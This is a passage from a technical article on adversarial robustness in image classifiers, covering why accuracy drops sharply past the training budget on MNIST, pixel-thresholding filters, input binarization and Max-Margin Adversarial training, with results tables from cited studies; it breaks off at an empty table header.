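Ordinary training gives a weak but precise feature, with strength 0.1 and noise 0.1, ten times the weight of a strong but noisy one, with strength 1 and noise 1. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.51 gives the strong feature five times the weight of the weak one, though the model still uses both. Ilyas and colleagues find a similar gradual shift in their Gaussian model of ℓ2 adversarial training.

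### Where real networks depart from the model

The noise in neighbouring pixels isn't independent, since a thicker pen stroke changes many of them at once, and this limits how much averaging can reduce it. With 100 equally strong features whose noise has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the margins is 0.066 instead of 0.02, and adding more features cannot bring it below 0.063. The steep drop on MNIST would therefore require features whose noise largely cancels out, or some other mechanism that gives different images nearly the same margin.

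A linear classifier also uses the same weights for every image, whereas a deep network can ignore a pattern near one image and respond to it near another. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* tests this by replacing 100 training images of a trained CIFAR-10 network with their adversarial versions and continuing training. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but it moved far less around 1,000 images that were left unchanged.

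With more than two classes, training can even discard features that an attacker cannot reverse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In its theoretical model, each of three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. All these features have the same mean strength μ and noise σ.

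A shared feature helps to tell the true class from only one of its two rivals. The loss depends on the higher-scoring rival, and therefore on the weaker of two noisy shared features, which has mean strength μ − σ/√π. An attacker can raise a rival's features while lowering those of the true class, which doubles the effect of the budget ε. Training therefore drops the shared features once ε exceeds half of μ − σ/√π, but keeps the exclusive ones until ε reaches half of μ. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.36 and 0.5. Training drops the shared features at the lower limit even though, as Wei and colleagues prove, keeping them would have increased robust accuracy at every budget below 0.5.

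They also measured the use of shared features in networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each pair of classes, they compared how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the two class scores on attacked images, and added up the positive similarities over all pairs. A higher total means the classes share more features.

| Training budget | Total at the most robust epoch | Total at the end of training |
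| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At the most robust epoch, networks trained with larger budgets rely less on shared features, as the theory predicts. This reliance falls gradually as the budget grows, with no sign of a cutoff, and the difference between budgets has almost disappeared by the end of training. The duration of training affects reliance on these features more than the budget does.

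### Invariance to fine patterns

The features that image networks use are unknown, but researchers can still measure which changes to an image don't affect a network's predictions. *Hold me tight!* measured margins along coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) patterns by using a version of DeepFool to search for the smallest perturbation within one frequency band that changed the prediction. A small perturbation is enough in a band the network relies on, while even a large one has no effect in a band it doesn't use.

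Ordinary networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins along coarse patterns and large ones along fine patterns. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even, which suggests that the network used patterns at all scales. Adversarial training, with ℓ2 budgets of 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet, enlarged the margins along fine patterns the most.

Two further experiments link these margins to features in the data. In the first, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every MNIST or ImageNet picture and trained new networks. The large margins moved to the other end of the spectrum, so the networks' architecture can't be the main reason for them. In the second, the researchers removed the fine patterns from the CIFAR-10 training images, and the network trained on those images was almost insensitive to them. Its accuracy on unfiltered test images fell only from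 93.03% to 89.67%, so fine patterns help with ordinary classification, but the network can mostly do without them.

All this fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks stop using fragile features, though one result from CIFAR-10 fits less well. The perturbations during training consisted almost entirely of coarse patterns, yet the margins grew most along fine ones. If training removed features because the attack had reversed them, the perturbations should have contained fine patterns at some point.

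The explanation in *Hold me tight!* is that a small shift in the training images can make a network switch to entirely different features. The paper shows such a switch on artificial data in which either of two directions was enough to separate the classes. Along one direction, the classes lay at +a and −a, and along the other they formed alternating stripes 10 units apart. When a was below 0.2, the network used the stripes and almost ignored the other direction. When a was above 0.5, it abruptly changed to a nearly straight boundary. Test accuracy was perfect in every version.

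Adversarial training may similarly change which features are easiest for a network to use, without directly attacking each feature the network discards. The budget would still influence which features the network keeps, but the network would not simply keep every feature stronger than ε.

### Whether invariance stops at the budget

In the linear model, a feature with zero weight never affects the prediction, but even the smallest change to a feature with positive weight affects the score. The model therefore doesn't ignore every change up to ε and respond only to larger ones. Accuracy drops past ε because the attack eventually overcomes the features that the classifier kept.

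For fine patterns, at least, the measurements on ImageNet also contradict the idea that a network learns to ignore only the perturbations the attacker could make during training. Adversarial training enlarged the network's margins along these patterns. If the idea were right, the margins should have stayed the same, because the ordinary network's were already much larger than the perturbations used in training.

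A recent experiment with known features also leaves open where invariance ends. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a small network to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. In one test, 30 features had an amplitude of 6 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, including two levels at which the ordinary network dropped none.

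This cleanly demonstrates that adversarial training can remove weak features and keep strong ones. But Elimadi set the attack at a tenth of the average input's ℓ2 length, or roughly 1, and no feature had an amplitude near that. A cutoff at 0.5 or 3 would have produced the same result. The network also reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them, so it has no decision boundary and no robust accuracy to drop.

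Tsipras and colleagues came closer with their linear MNIST classifier, because the pixels had many different correlations with the label, which made the cutoff visible. But they used only one budget. A stronger test would be to train the same deep network at several budgets, on data with features of many known strengths, and check whether the weakest surviving feature is always just stronger than ε. One would also have to measure how the network responds to each feature at perturbations below and above the budget, because a non-linear network, unlike a linear one, can respond to large changes in a feature but not to small ones, for example by applying a threshold to a pixel's grey value.

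## Pixel thresholding in robust MNIST models

Robust MNIST networks do apply such thresholds, which Mądry and colleagues found by looking at the weights. They compared an ordinarily trained network with two adversarially trained ones that differed only in their random starting weights. The first layer has 32 filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and add up the pixels beneath them. The robust networks used only three of these filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just multiplies each pixel's grey value x by a constant α. The network then subtracts another constant, β, and sets negative results to zero, so the layer computes

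$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(\alpha x-\beta,\;0)$$

The output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α and rises in a straight line for brighter ones.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the thresholds at grey values of 0.3 and 0.7, which are ε and 1 − ε for the training budget of 0.3. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports many single-weight filters in another MNIST network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but none in networks trained against ℓ2 attacks or ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes). Thresholding therefore occurs in more than one training run and depends on the norm used in training.

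### Why the protection has a limit

Most MNIST pixels are completely black (0) or completely white (1). With α = 1, the two kinds of filter respond to them as follows:

| Pixel | Grey value | Threshold at 0.3 | Threshold at 0.7 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, raised by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| White | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
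| White, lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| White, lowered by 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

An attack within the training budget can't change either filter's output on a black pixel. It can change both outputs on a white pixel, but only by the same amount, so a later layer that subtracts one from the other would cancel the change. It is unclear whether the trained networks do this. At a perturbation size of 0.4, the attacker can push every background pixel past a filter's threshold at once.

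Thresholding could be the mechanism, missing from the linear feature model, that gives different images nearly the same margin. Suppose an image has 600 background pixels, and the later layers add up the amount by which each exceeds the threshold of 0.3, as evidence for a wrong class. The network misclassifies the image when this sum reaches the correct class's lead, c. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can add 600(ε − 0.3), so the margin is 0.3 + c/600. Without the threshold, the margin would be c/600, so the threshold adds 0.3 to every image's margin, regardless of its lead.

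An ℓ2 attack limits the combined size of its changes to all the pixels. Raising all 600 to 0.31 would take an ℓ2 length of 7.6, so it is more efficient to change a few pixels a lot. The most efficient choice is to raise each chosen pixel to 0.6, twice the threshold, which gives an ℓ2 margin of √(1.2c).

| Lead of the correct class | ℓ∞ margin without threshold | ℓ∞ margin with threshold | ℓ2 margin with threshold | Pixels changed by the ℓ2 attack |
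| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.0025 | 0.3025 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 2.7 | 20 |

The two images are misclassified at almost the same ℓ∞ perturbation size, but one requires an ℓ2 perturbation twice as large as the other does. Accuracy therefore falls steeply as the ℓ∞ perturbation grows and more gradually as the ℓ2 perturbation grows.

In real networks, unlike in this example, the layers behind the threshold must be more sensitive than an ordinary network to whatever gets through. If adversarial training only added 0.3 to the margins of an undefended network, accuracy at 0.4 would be about 74%, the same as the undefended network's accuracy at 0.1. The measured accuracy is close to zero. Schott and colleagues found some evidence for this sensitivity. When pixels could be changed by any amount, changing four was enough to fool Mądry's model on half of the images, whereas an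 ordinary network took nine.

A plausible reason is that training never penalises the network for reacting strongly to a black pixel pushed past the threshold, because no attack within the perturbation limit used in training can push one that far. The information needed to classify the image is still there at 0.4, where the last column of the first table has 0.1 for background and 0.3 for ink. A network trained at 0.4 can use this information and keeps 77% accuracy.

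### Why gradient attacks miss ℓ2 perturbations

Thresholds also explain why the ℓ2 curve that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD was too high. Most of the image is black background, where the threshold filters are off and their gradient is zero, so an ℓ2 attack can't use the gradient to find which pixels to raise. Starting from a random perturbation of length 2 doesn't help, because spread evenly over 784 pixels it changes each one by only 0.07.

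Tramèr and Boneh compared gradient attacks with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. It starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the networks had these accuracies on 1,000 test images:

| Network | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
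| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Of the three attacks, the Boundary Attack is the weakest on the other two networks but by far the strongest on the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For two images, Tramèr and Boneh plotted that network's loss along the directions the two kinds of attack found. The loss rose in sharp steps, as it would if pixels were crossing a threshold.

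ℓ∞ attacks don't have this problem. Within the training budget, the perturbed black and white pixels never cross a threshold, so the loss is smooth and PGD works well. Beyond it, the random start helps. If PGD begins with a uniformly random change of up to 0.4 in either direction, one black pixel in eight starts above 0.3, where the filter has a gradient.

The true ℓ2 curve is therefore much lower than the PGD curve, though it still seems to fall more gradually than the ℓ∞ curve. Schott and colleagues put the median ℓ2 margin of Mądry's model at 1.4, whereas the original PGD curve implied more than 5. Tramèr and Boneh's network still has 11.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 perturbation of 2, about 1.4 times that median. In the ℓ∞ norm, the median is 0.34, and accuracy is practically zero at 0.4, only 1.2 times the median.

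Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lose accuracy gradually as the perturbation grows for a different reason, because they don't learn thresholding filters. An ℓ2 attack of size 2 can turn four pixels from black to white, and thresholding individual pixels can't prevent that.

### Binarizing the input

If thresholding makes MNIST networks robust, adding it to an ordinary network should have a similar effect. Schott and colleagues tested the simplest version, binarization, which sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. They applied it to an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) and to their own model, ABS, which learns what each digit looks like. Neither was adversarially trained.

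| Model | Clean accuracy | Median ℓ∞ margin | Accuracy at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 99.1% | 0.08 | 0% |
| CNN, binarized input | 98.5% | 0.34 | 64% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23 | 8% |
| ABS, binarized input | 99.0% | 0.44 | 77% |
| Mądry's model | 98.8% | 0.34 | 88% |

Binarization alone raises the CNN's median margin from 0.08 to 0.34, the same as for Mądry's model. Schott and colleagues conclude that Mądry's model does not perform much better than simple binarization. This is fair for the median, but at a perturbation size of 0.3 the adversarially trained model is 24 percentage points more accurate. The gap could be larger, because binarization has no useful gradient and the attacks had to use substitutes.

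If every pixel were black or white, binarization could protect an image against any perturbation smaller than 0.5, because no pixel could cross the threshold. The measured margins are smaller because MNIST digits have grey edges. A change of 0.1 can flip a pixel with a value of 0.4, and an attack of size 0.3 can flip every pixel between 0.2 and 0.8.

These grey pixels also make the drop less sharp. The binarized CNN loses 14 percentage points of accuracy between 0.3 and 0.34, while Mądry's model loses 38. Thresholding can therefore move the drop to larger perturbations, but it doesn't by itself make all images fail at about the same perturbation size. Adversarial training probably also makes the later layers less sensitive to changes in the grey edges, so the black and white pixels determine where the network fails.

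Robust MNIST models ignore so much of the input that they miss some changes to the digit itself, so some of the invariance that counts as robustness is a mistake. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) show two images that a person reads as a 1 and a 4 but that become identical after binarization. They also built an attack that tries to change the digit a person sees without changing the model's prediction. With ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, the attack changed people's answers for 21% of images. On those images, robust models agreed with the new human label less than 5% of the time.

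### Thresholds added by hand

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) explains theoretically why thresholds help so much on this kind of data. It compares two artificial datasets in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. In the first, the pixels have Gaussian noise, and no learning method can produce a robust classifier without many more examples. In the second, every pixel is +1 or −1, with some chance of being flipped. A threshold at 0 exactly undoes any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is still enough to learn a classifier that is also robust.

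They then replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). With ε = 0.1 and ordinary training, the network was nearly as robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 as the best models of the time. Adversarially trained networks with these filters needed significantly fewer training images to become robust.

Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features of their robust networks into new networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD could fool the resulting models on every test image.

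The likely explanation is that ReLU filters and binarization treat white pixels differently. When an attack lowers a white pixel by 0.3, binarization still returns 1, but ReLU(x − 0.3) falls from 0.7 to 0.4. An ordinary network can fail when pixels change by 0.08, so changing only the white pixels may be enough to fool it. Subtracting one filter's output from the other's would cancel the change, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for this. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, an attack could change white pixels by only 0.1, which may be why their version worked. Mądry and colleagues don't describe their hand-built models in detail, so this explanation is partly a guess.

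None of these experiments shows that the threshold's position determines where accuracy drops. A direct test would take a trained network, move its thresholds from 0.3 to 0.35, leave all other weights unchanged and check whether the drop also moves by 0.05. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Schmidt and colleagues came closest, because they trained networks with thresholds in several positions. But for each test budget they plotted only the best accuracy over all positions, so the plot doesn't show where any single network fails. In their adversarially trained networks, the threshold always equalled the training budget, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

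*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* instead varied the number of threshold filters in networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together. With one training method, changing the relative step sizes of the three attacks reduced the number of these filters and improved accuracy against attacks that don't use gradients. Across models, however, the paper found no consistent relation between the number of filters and performance.

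Researchers have inspected the filters only of networks trained with a budget of 0.3, so it is unclear whether networks trained with smaller budgets also use thresholds. PGD-0.1 still classifies almost half of the test images correctly at 0.2, twice its training budget. Its accuracy would be lower if it applied a threshold at 0.1 and its later layers were very sensitive. Its later layers may be less sensitive, or it may not use thresholds at all.

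### Making images more or less black and white

If thresholds matter, robustness should depend on how close the pixels are to black and white. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed this property while keeping the images recognisable. They smoothed MNIST digits to give them wider grey edges, and they saturated CIFAR-10 photographs with the formula

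$$\hat{x}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

which leaves the image unchanged at p = 2 and pushes pixels towards 0 or 1 as p grows. A pixel with a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. They trained and tested new networks on each version, with the usual budgets of 0.3 and 8/255.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
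| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Smoothing hardly affects ordinary accuracy on MNIST, but it lowers robust accuracy by 12 percentage points. Saturation almost doubles robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a saturation level of p = 16, the adversarially trained network is only half a point less accurate at the perturbation size it was trained on than on clean images, compared with 42 points on the original photographs, so its accuracy curve starts out flat, as it does on MNIST.

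A weak attack can't explain the result for binarized MNIST, because Ding, Lui and colleagues proved that a network's robust error on these images was at most 3.00%. They used a training method that gives a proven upper bound on this error. On the original digits, the same method gave a bound of 37.70%.

They also tested two other explanations. Pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting the attack move pixels outside the valid range barely changed the results. Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart. To control for this, they reduced the contrast of binarized MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of a smoothed version. The network trained on the low-contrast images still scored 98.6% under attack, compared with 91.3% for the network trained on smoothed images.

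Thresholding fits both results. Its output doesn't change when a black pixel gets darker, and it works just as well on the low-contrast images. Their pixels are all about 0.09 or 0.91, so a threshold halfway between these values still separates them after changes of up to 0.41. Ding, Lui and colleagues leave the cause open. They tested only at the perturbation size used in training, so their results cover the flat part of the accuracy curve but not the drop beyond it.

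### Why natural images offer no such shortcut

Pixel values in a natural photograph span the whole range, so some are close to any given threshold. If the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attack of size 4/255 could push 96 of them across a threshold, one of size 8/255 could push 193, and one of size 12/255 could push 289. The number grows steadily as the attack gets larger, with no jump at the training budget. On MNIST, no black pixel can cross a threshold of 0.3 until the attack exceeds 0.3, at which point all of them can. This would explain why accuracy declines steadily on CIFAR-10 and collapses on MNIST.

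Thresholding a photograph also discards differences in brightness that help identify the object. Accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images falls from 95.0% to 80.3% when every pixel becomes 0 or 1, while on MNIST it falls by less than one point. When Schmidt and colleagues added threshold filters to a CIFAR-10 network, they saw no significant difference in robustness.

A threshold at 0.3 protects the black background of any digit, including digits the network has never seen. Without a general rule like this, a network has to learn from the training images what to ignore, and what it learns may not carry over to new images. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. This gap helps explain why CIFAR-10 models lose so much accuracy even under perturbations no larger than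 those they were trained on.

This explanation is harder to apply to Fashion-MNIST, whose clothes have many intermediate greys. Adversarial training at 0.3 gives a robust accuracy of only 65.3%, according to Ding, Lui and colleagues. When they reduced the same pictures to black-and-white outlines, robust accuracy rose to 86.6%, as expected if the network thresholds pixels. But the accuracy of Durgule's network, trained at 0.1 on the original pictures, also drops steeply just beyond 0.1. Thresholds could still protect the black background around the clothes, and inspecting the network's first-layer weights could show whether it has them.

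## MMA training: a separate budget for each example

Fixed-budget adversarial training attacks every image at the same size ε, however close the image is to the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues designed Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training to avoid this. It attacks each image at its current margin and increases that margin until it reaches a ceiling, d_max. If margins cluster just past ε because training rewards larger ones too little, MMA training should increase them further, towards d_max.

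### The objective

Let S⁺ be the training images that the model currently classifies correctly and S⁻ the ones it gets wrong. MMA training minimizes

$$\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

where d_θ is the margin, J is an ordinary classification loss and β balances the two sums. The first sum is a hinge loss. With a ceiling of 0.45, an image with margin 0.2 contributes 0.25, one with margin 0.4 contributes 0.05, and one with margin 0.45 or more contributes nothing. Below the ceiling, raising a margin by 0.01 always lowers the sum by 0.01, whereas the logistic loss with a fixed budget rewards each further increase less and less. Misclassified images have a margin of zero, so the model first has to learn to classify them, which is the job of the second sum.

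Support vector machines (SVMs), an older family of classifiers, also maximize margins. The standard version for separable data maximizes the smallest margin in the training set, whereas MMA training maximizes the average. Suppose one classifier has margins of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 on three images, and another has 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The first is better under the SVM objective, and the second is better under the MMA objective if the ceiling is at least 0.6. Ding and colleagues note that their method could also maximize the smallest margin, but leave this for future work.

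The area under a robustness curve is the mean margin, so minimizing the hinge loss in effect maximizes the area under the training set's curve between 0 and d_max. Curves with very different shapes can have the same area. For example, a curve that stays at 100% up to 0.4 and then falls to zero has the same area as one that falls in a straight line from 100% at 0 to zero at 0.8. If d_max is at least 0.8, both curves give the same hinge loss, so the objective does not favour a gradual decline over a sudden drop.

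### Why lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

Gradient descent requires computing how the margin changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the set of allowed perturbations stays the same when the weights change. Here the allowed perturbations are those that reach the decision boundary, which moves when the weights change.

Ding and colleagues solve this in their Proposition 2.1. Let L(δ, θ) be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, which is zero on the boundary, and let δ* be the shortest successful perturbation. Then

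$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta(x,y)=-C\,\frac{\partial L(\delta^*,\theta)}{\partial\theta},\qquad C=\frac{\left\langle \frac{\partial\|\delta^*\|}{\partial\delta},\,\frac{\partial L(\delta^*,\theta)}{\partial\delta}\right\rangle}{\left\|\frac{\partial L(\delta^*,\theta)}{\partial\delta}\right\|_2^2}$$

The printed proposition lacks the minus sign, but the first-order condition in its proof requires it. C is positive, so lowering the loss at δ* raises the margin. In the ℓ2 norm, C is 1 divided by the slope of the loss at the boundary.

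A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the loss at perturbation size δ is 5(δ − 0.2), so the margin is 0.2. A training step lowers the loss at 0.2 from 0 to −0.1. With a slope of 5, the attacker now needs another 0.02 of perturbation to bring the loss back to zero, so the margin grows to 0.22.

Changing this curve to δ − 0.1 counted as an improvement with a fixed budget of 0.3. MMA training would penalize the same change, because it raises the loss at δ = 0.2 from 0 to 0.1.

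The formula requires a smooth loss and a smooth norm. For ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm, Proposition 2.2 gives a weaker guarantee that some change of the weights lowers the loss at δ*, and that lowering this loss increases the margin. Both results assume that δ* is unique. If two boundary points are equally close to the image, moving the boundary away from only one of them does not change the margin.

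Ding and colleagues found the gradient of L unstable because the strongest wrong class can change from one step to the next. So they search for δ* with a smoothed version of L that includes all the wrong classes, then train with cross-entropy at that point. The smoothed loss is zero exactly where the correct class has a probability of one half, which is at or slightly before the true boundary.

In fixed-budget training, the cross-entropy gradient can become tiny for a safe image because it is proportional to the total probability of the wrong classes. MMA training avoids this by computing the loss at δ*, where that probability is always 0.5, however large the margin. Once the margin reaches the ceiling, MMA training stops trying to increase it.

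The algorithm also leaves out the factor C, and Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) object in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that it therefore doesn't follow the true gradient of the margin. The same reduction in loss enlarges a margin ten times as much where the slope is 0.5 as where it is 5, so without C the training steps give some images too much weight and others too little. Each image's term still points in a direction that enlarges its margin, but the sum of the terms no longer points in the direction that increases the average margin fastest.

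### One training step

Nobody can compute δ* exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it with PGD followed by a bisection search. On MNIST, with a ceiling of 0.45, a step goes as follows:

1. The program sorts the batch into images that the network classifies correctly and images that it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, it looks up the margin it found in the previous epoch (or takes 0.1 in the first epoch) and runs 40 steps of PGD at that size.
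3. It keeps the direction of the resulting perturbation and changes only the length. If the perturbation fooled the network, the boundary lies between zero and the current length. If not, the program looks between the current length and 0.4725, which is 1.05 times the ceiling. Ten halvings of the interval locate the crossing.
4. It stores the length as the image's new margin. If the length is below 0.45, the attacked image joins the training batch.

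Ten halvings are precise enough, since they shrink the interval between 0.3 and 0.4725 to a width of about 0.0002. The search direction is less reliable, because another direction may reach the boundary sooner. If it does, the estimated margin is too large and the attacked image lies beyond the true boundary, where lowering the loss no longer guarantees a larger margin. If the estimate exceeds the ceiling, training leaves out the attacked image, even if the true margin is small.

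Ding and colleagues ran into a related problem on CIFAR-10. When they trained only on misclassified clean images and attacked correct ones, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD searched less efficiently. They therefore added the ordinary loss on all clean images, with a weight of 1/3, and gave the MMA loss a weight of 2/3. Writing CE for cross-entropy, the combined loss is

$$\sum_{\text{wrong}}\mathrm{CE}(x)+\tfrac13\sum_{\text{correct}}\mathrm{CE}(x)+\tfrac23\sum_{\text{correct},\;d<d_{\max}}\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta^*)$$

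Ding and colleagues had also tried equal weights and the reverse weighting in early CIFAR-10 runs, but these did worse. With a ceiling of 32/255, adding the clean loss lowered clean accuracy from 86.11% to 84.36% and raised average robust accuracy over eight test budgets from 21.14% to 22.51%. One would expect more weight on clean images to do the opposite. Ding and colleagues attribute the result to the attack, since a steeper loss gives PGD a better gradient and the network then trains on stronger adversarial examples.

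### MNIST: the drop moves to the ceiling

MMA-0.45, the model with an ℓ∞ ceiling of 0.45, classifies 92.59% of MNIST test images correctly at a perturbation size of 0.3 and 85.24% at 0.4. PGD-0.3 has about the same accuracy at 0.3 but only 0.22% at 0.4.

But ordinary PGD training reaches 87.28% accuracy at 0.4 when its single budget grows gradually to 0.45, so separate budgets aren't what removed the drop. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that MMA training has no advantage here, and suspect that the task is too easy to need a separate budget for each image.

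MMA-0.45 was tested only up to 0.4, so its curve ends before its ceiling of 0.45. Its accuracy must fall by roughly 75 points between 0.4 and 0.5, because at 0.5 every image can be turned entirely grey, which limits any classifier to about 10%. MMA training has moved the drop almost as far as the images allow. We can't tell from this model whether the ceiling itself also causes a drop, because it is so close to the grey-image limit.

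The ℓ2 models on MNIST are more informative, because one of them has a low ceiling and Ding and colleagues tested it well past that. In this table, the last column gives the lower and upper quartiles of the margins that the CW attack found:

| Model | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Margin quartiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-2.0 | 98.76% | 94.82% | 72.70% | 14.20% | 0.21% | 1.85, 2.82 |
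| MMA-2.0 | 99.27% | 95.59% | 68.37% | 6.03% | 0.01% | 1.81, 2.58 |
| PGD-3.0 | 97.14% | 90.01% | 71.03% | 38.93% | 4.71% | 1.79, 3.39 |
| MMA-4.0 | 98.71% | 93.93% | 74.01% | 39.34% | 5.24% | 1.86, 3.52 |
| MMA-6.0 | 98.32% | 93.16% | 72.63% | 38.78% | 8.69% | 1.84, 3.61 |

MMA-2.0 loses 62 points of accuracy between perturbation sizes 2 and 3, slightly more than PGD-2.0 does, and its margins are more tightly clustered. A second run with different random starting weights lost 60 points. Giving each image its own budget therefore didn't reduce the drop when the ceiling was low. The hinge would lead one to expect this, since it gives no further reward once a margin exceeds 2.

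With a ceiling of 4, accuracy declines much more gradually. Raising the ceiling to 6 changes the curve very little, probably because the network can push few images' margins that high. Even with a ceiling of 6, three quarters of the margins are below 3.61.

MMA training does have an advantage in this norm. MMA-4.0 is about as robust as PGD-3.0 or slightly more robust at every perturbation size tested, and it misclassifies less than half as many clean images.

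### CIFAR-10: a slower decline, but no larger average margin

On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, Ding and colleagues used ceilings of 12, 20 and 32/255. The last column averages robust accuracy over test budgets from 4/255 to 32/255:

| Model | Clean | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 20.03% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 23.21% |
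| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% | 23.65% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 1.43% | 19.15% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% | 3.25% | 21.65% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 22.51% |

MMA-32 and PGD-8 have similar accuracy on clean images and at 8/255, but MMA-32's accuracy falls more slowly beyond that. It loses 60% of its robust accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255, while PGD-8 loses 73%. PGD-16's accuracy falls even more slowly, and its average accuracy is higher, but its clean accuracy is 15 points lower.

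TRADES has slightly higher clean accuracy than MMA-32 and a higher average robust accuracy, and it falls behind only at perturbations of 16/255 and larger. The area under each curve gives a mean margin of about 8.9/255 for MMA-32, 8.8/255 for PGD-16 and 9.3/255 for TRADES. So TRADES has the largest average margin, even though MMA is the method designed to maximize it. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES model instead of training it themselves.

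Neither MMA-12 nor MMA-20 shows an abrupt drop in accuracy when tested past its ceiling. MMA-12 loses 19 points between 8/255 and 12/255 and 13 points between 12/255 and 16/255. As with fixed budgets on this dataset, the models misclassify most images long before the attack reaches the ceiling.

The clearest evidence that separate budgets have an effect is the ℓ2 margins of 500 training images. At the end of training, 20.4% of them had margins below 0.05 for MMA-3.0, compared with 37.8% for PGD-2.5. Ding and colleagues conclude that MMA training, unlike fixed-budget training, keeps optimizing the margins of hard images.

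That comparison favors MMA training, because 2.5 is a very large fixed budget for this dataset. PGD-2.5 misclassifies 35% of clean test images and MMA-3.0 only 18%, so much of the difference may come from images that PGD-2.5 never learned to classify. A well-chosen fixed budget gives nearly the same distribution of margins as MMA training. PGD-1.0 misclassifies 17% of clean test images, and its margins on test images have quartiles of 0.30 and 1.62, compared with 0.26 and 1.62 for MMA-2.0 and 0.21 and 1.73 for MMA-3.0.

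MMA training makes a careful choice of perturbation budget less important. Raising its maximum ℓ2 budget from 1 to 3 lowers clean accuracy from 88% to 82%, while raising a fixed budget from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers clean accuracy from 89% to 65%.

### How much of the slower decline is real

The accuracies so far include transfer attacks. White-box attacks, which use only the tested model's own gradients, give a much better impression of MMA-32:

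| Test budget | MMA-32, white-box | MMA-32, with transfer | PGD-16, white-box | PGD-16, with transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
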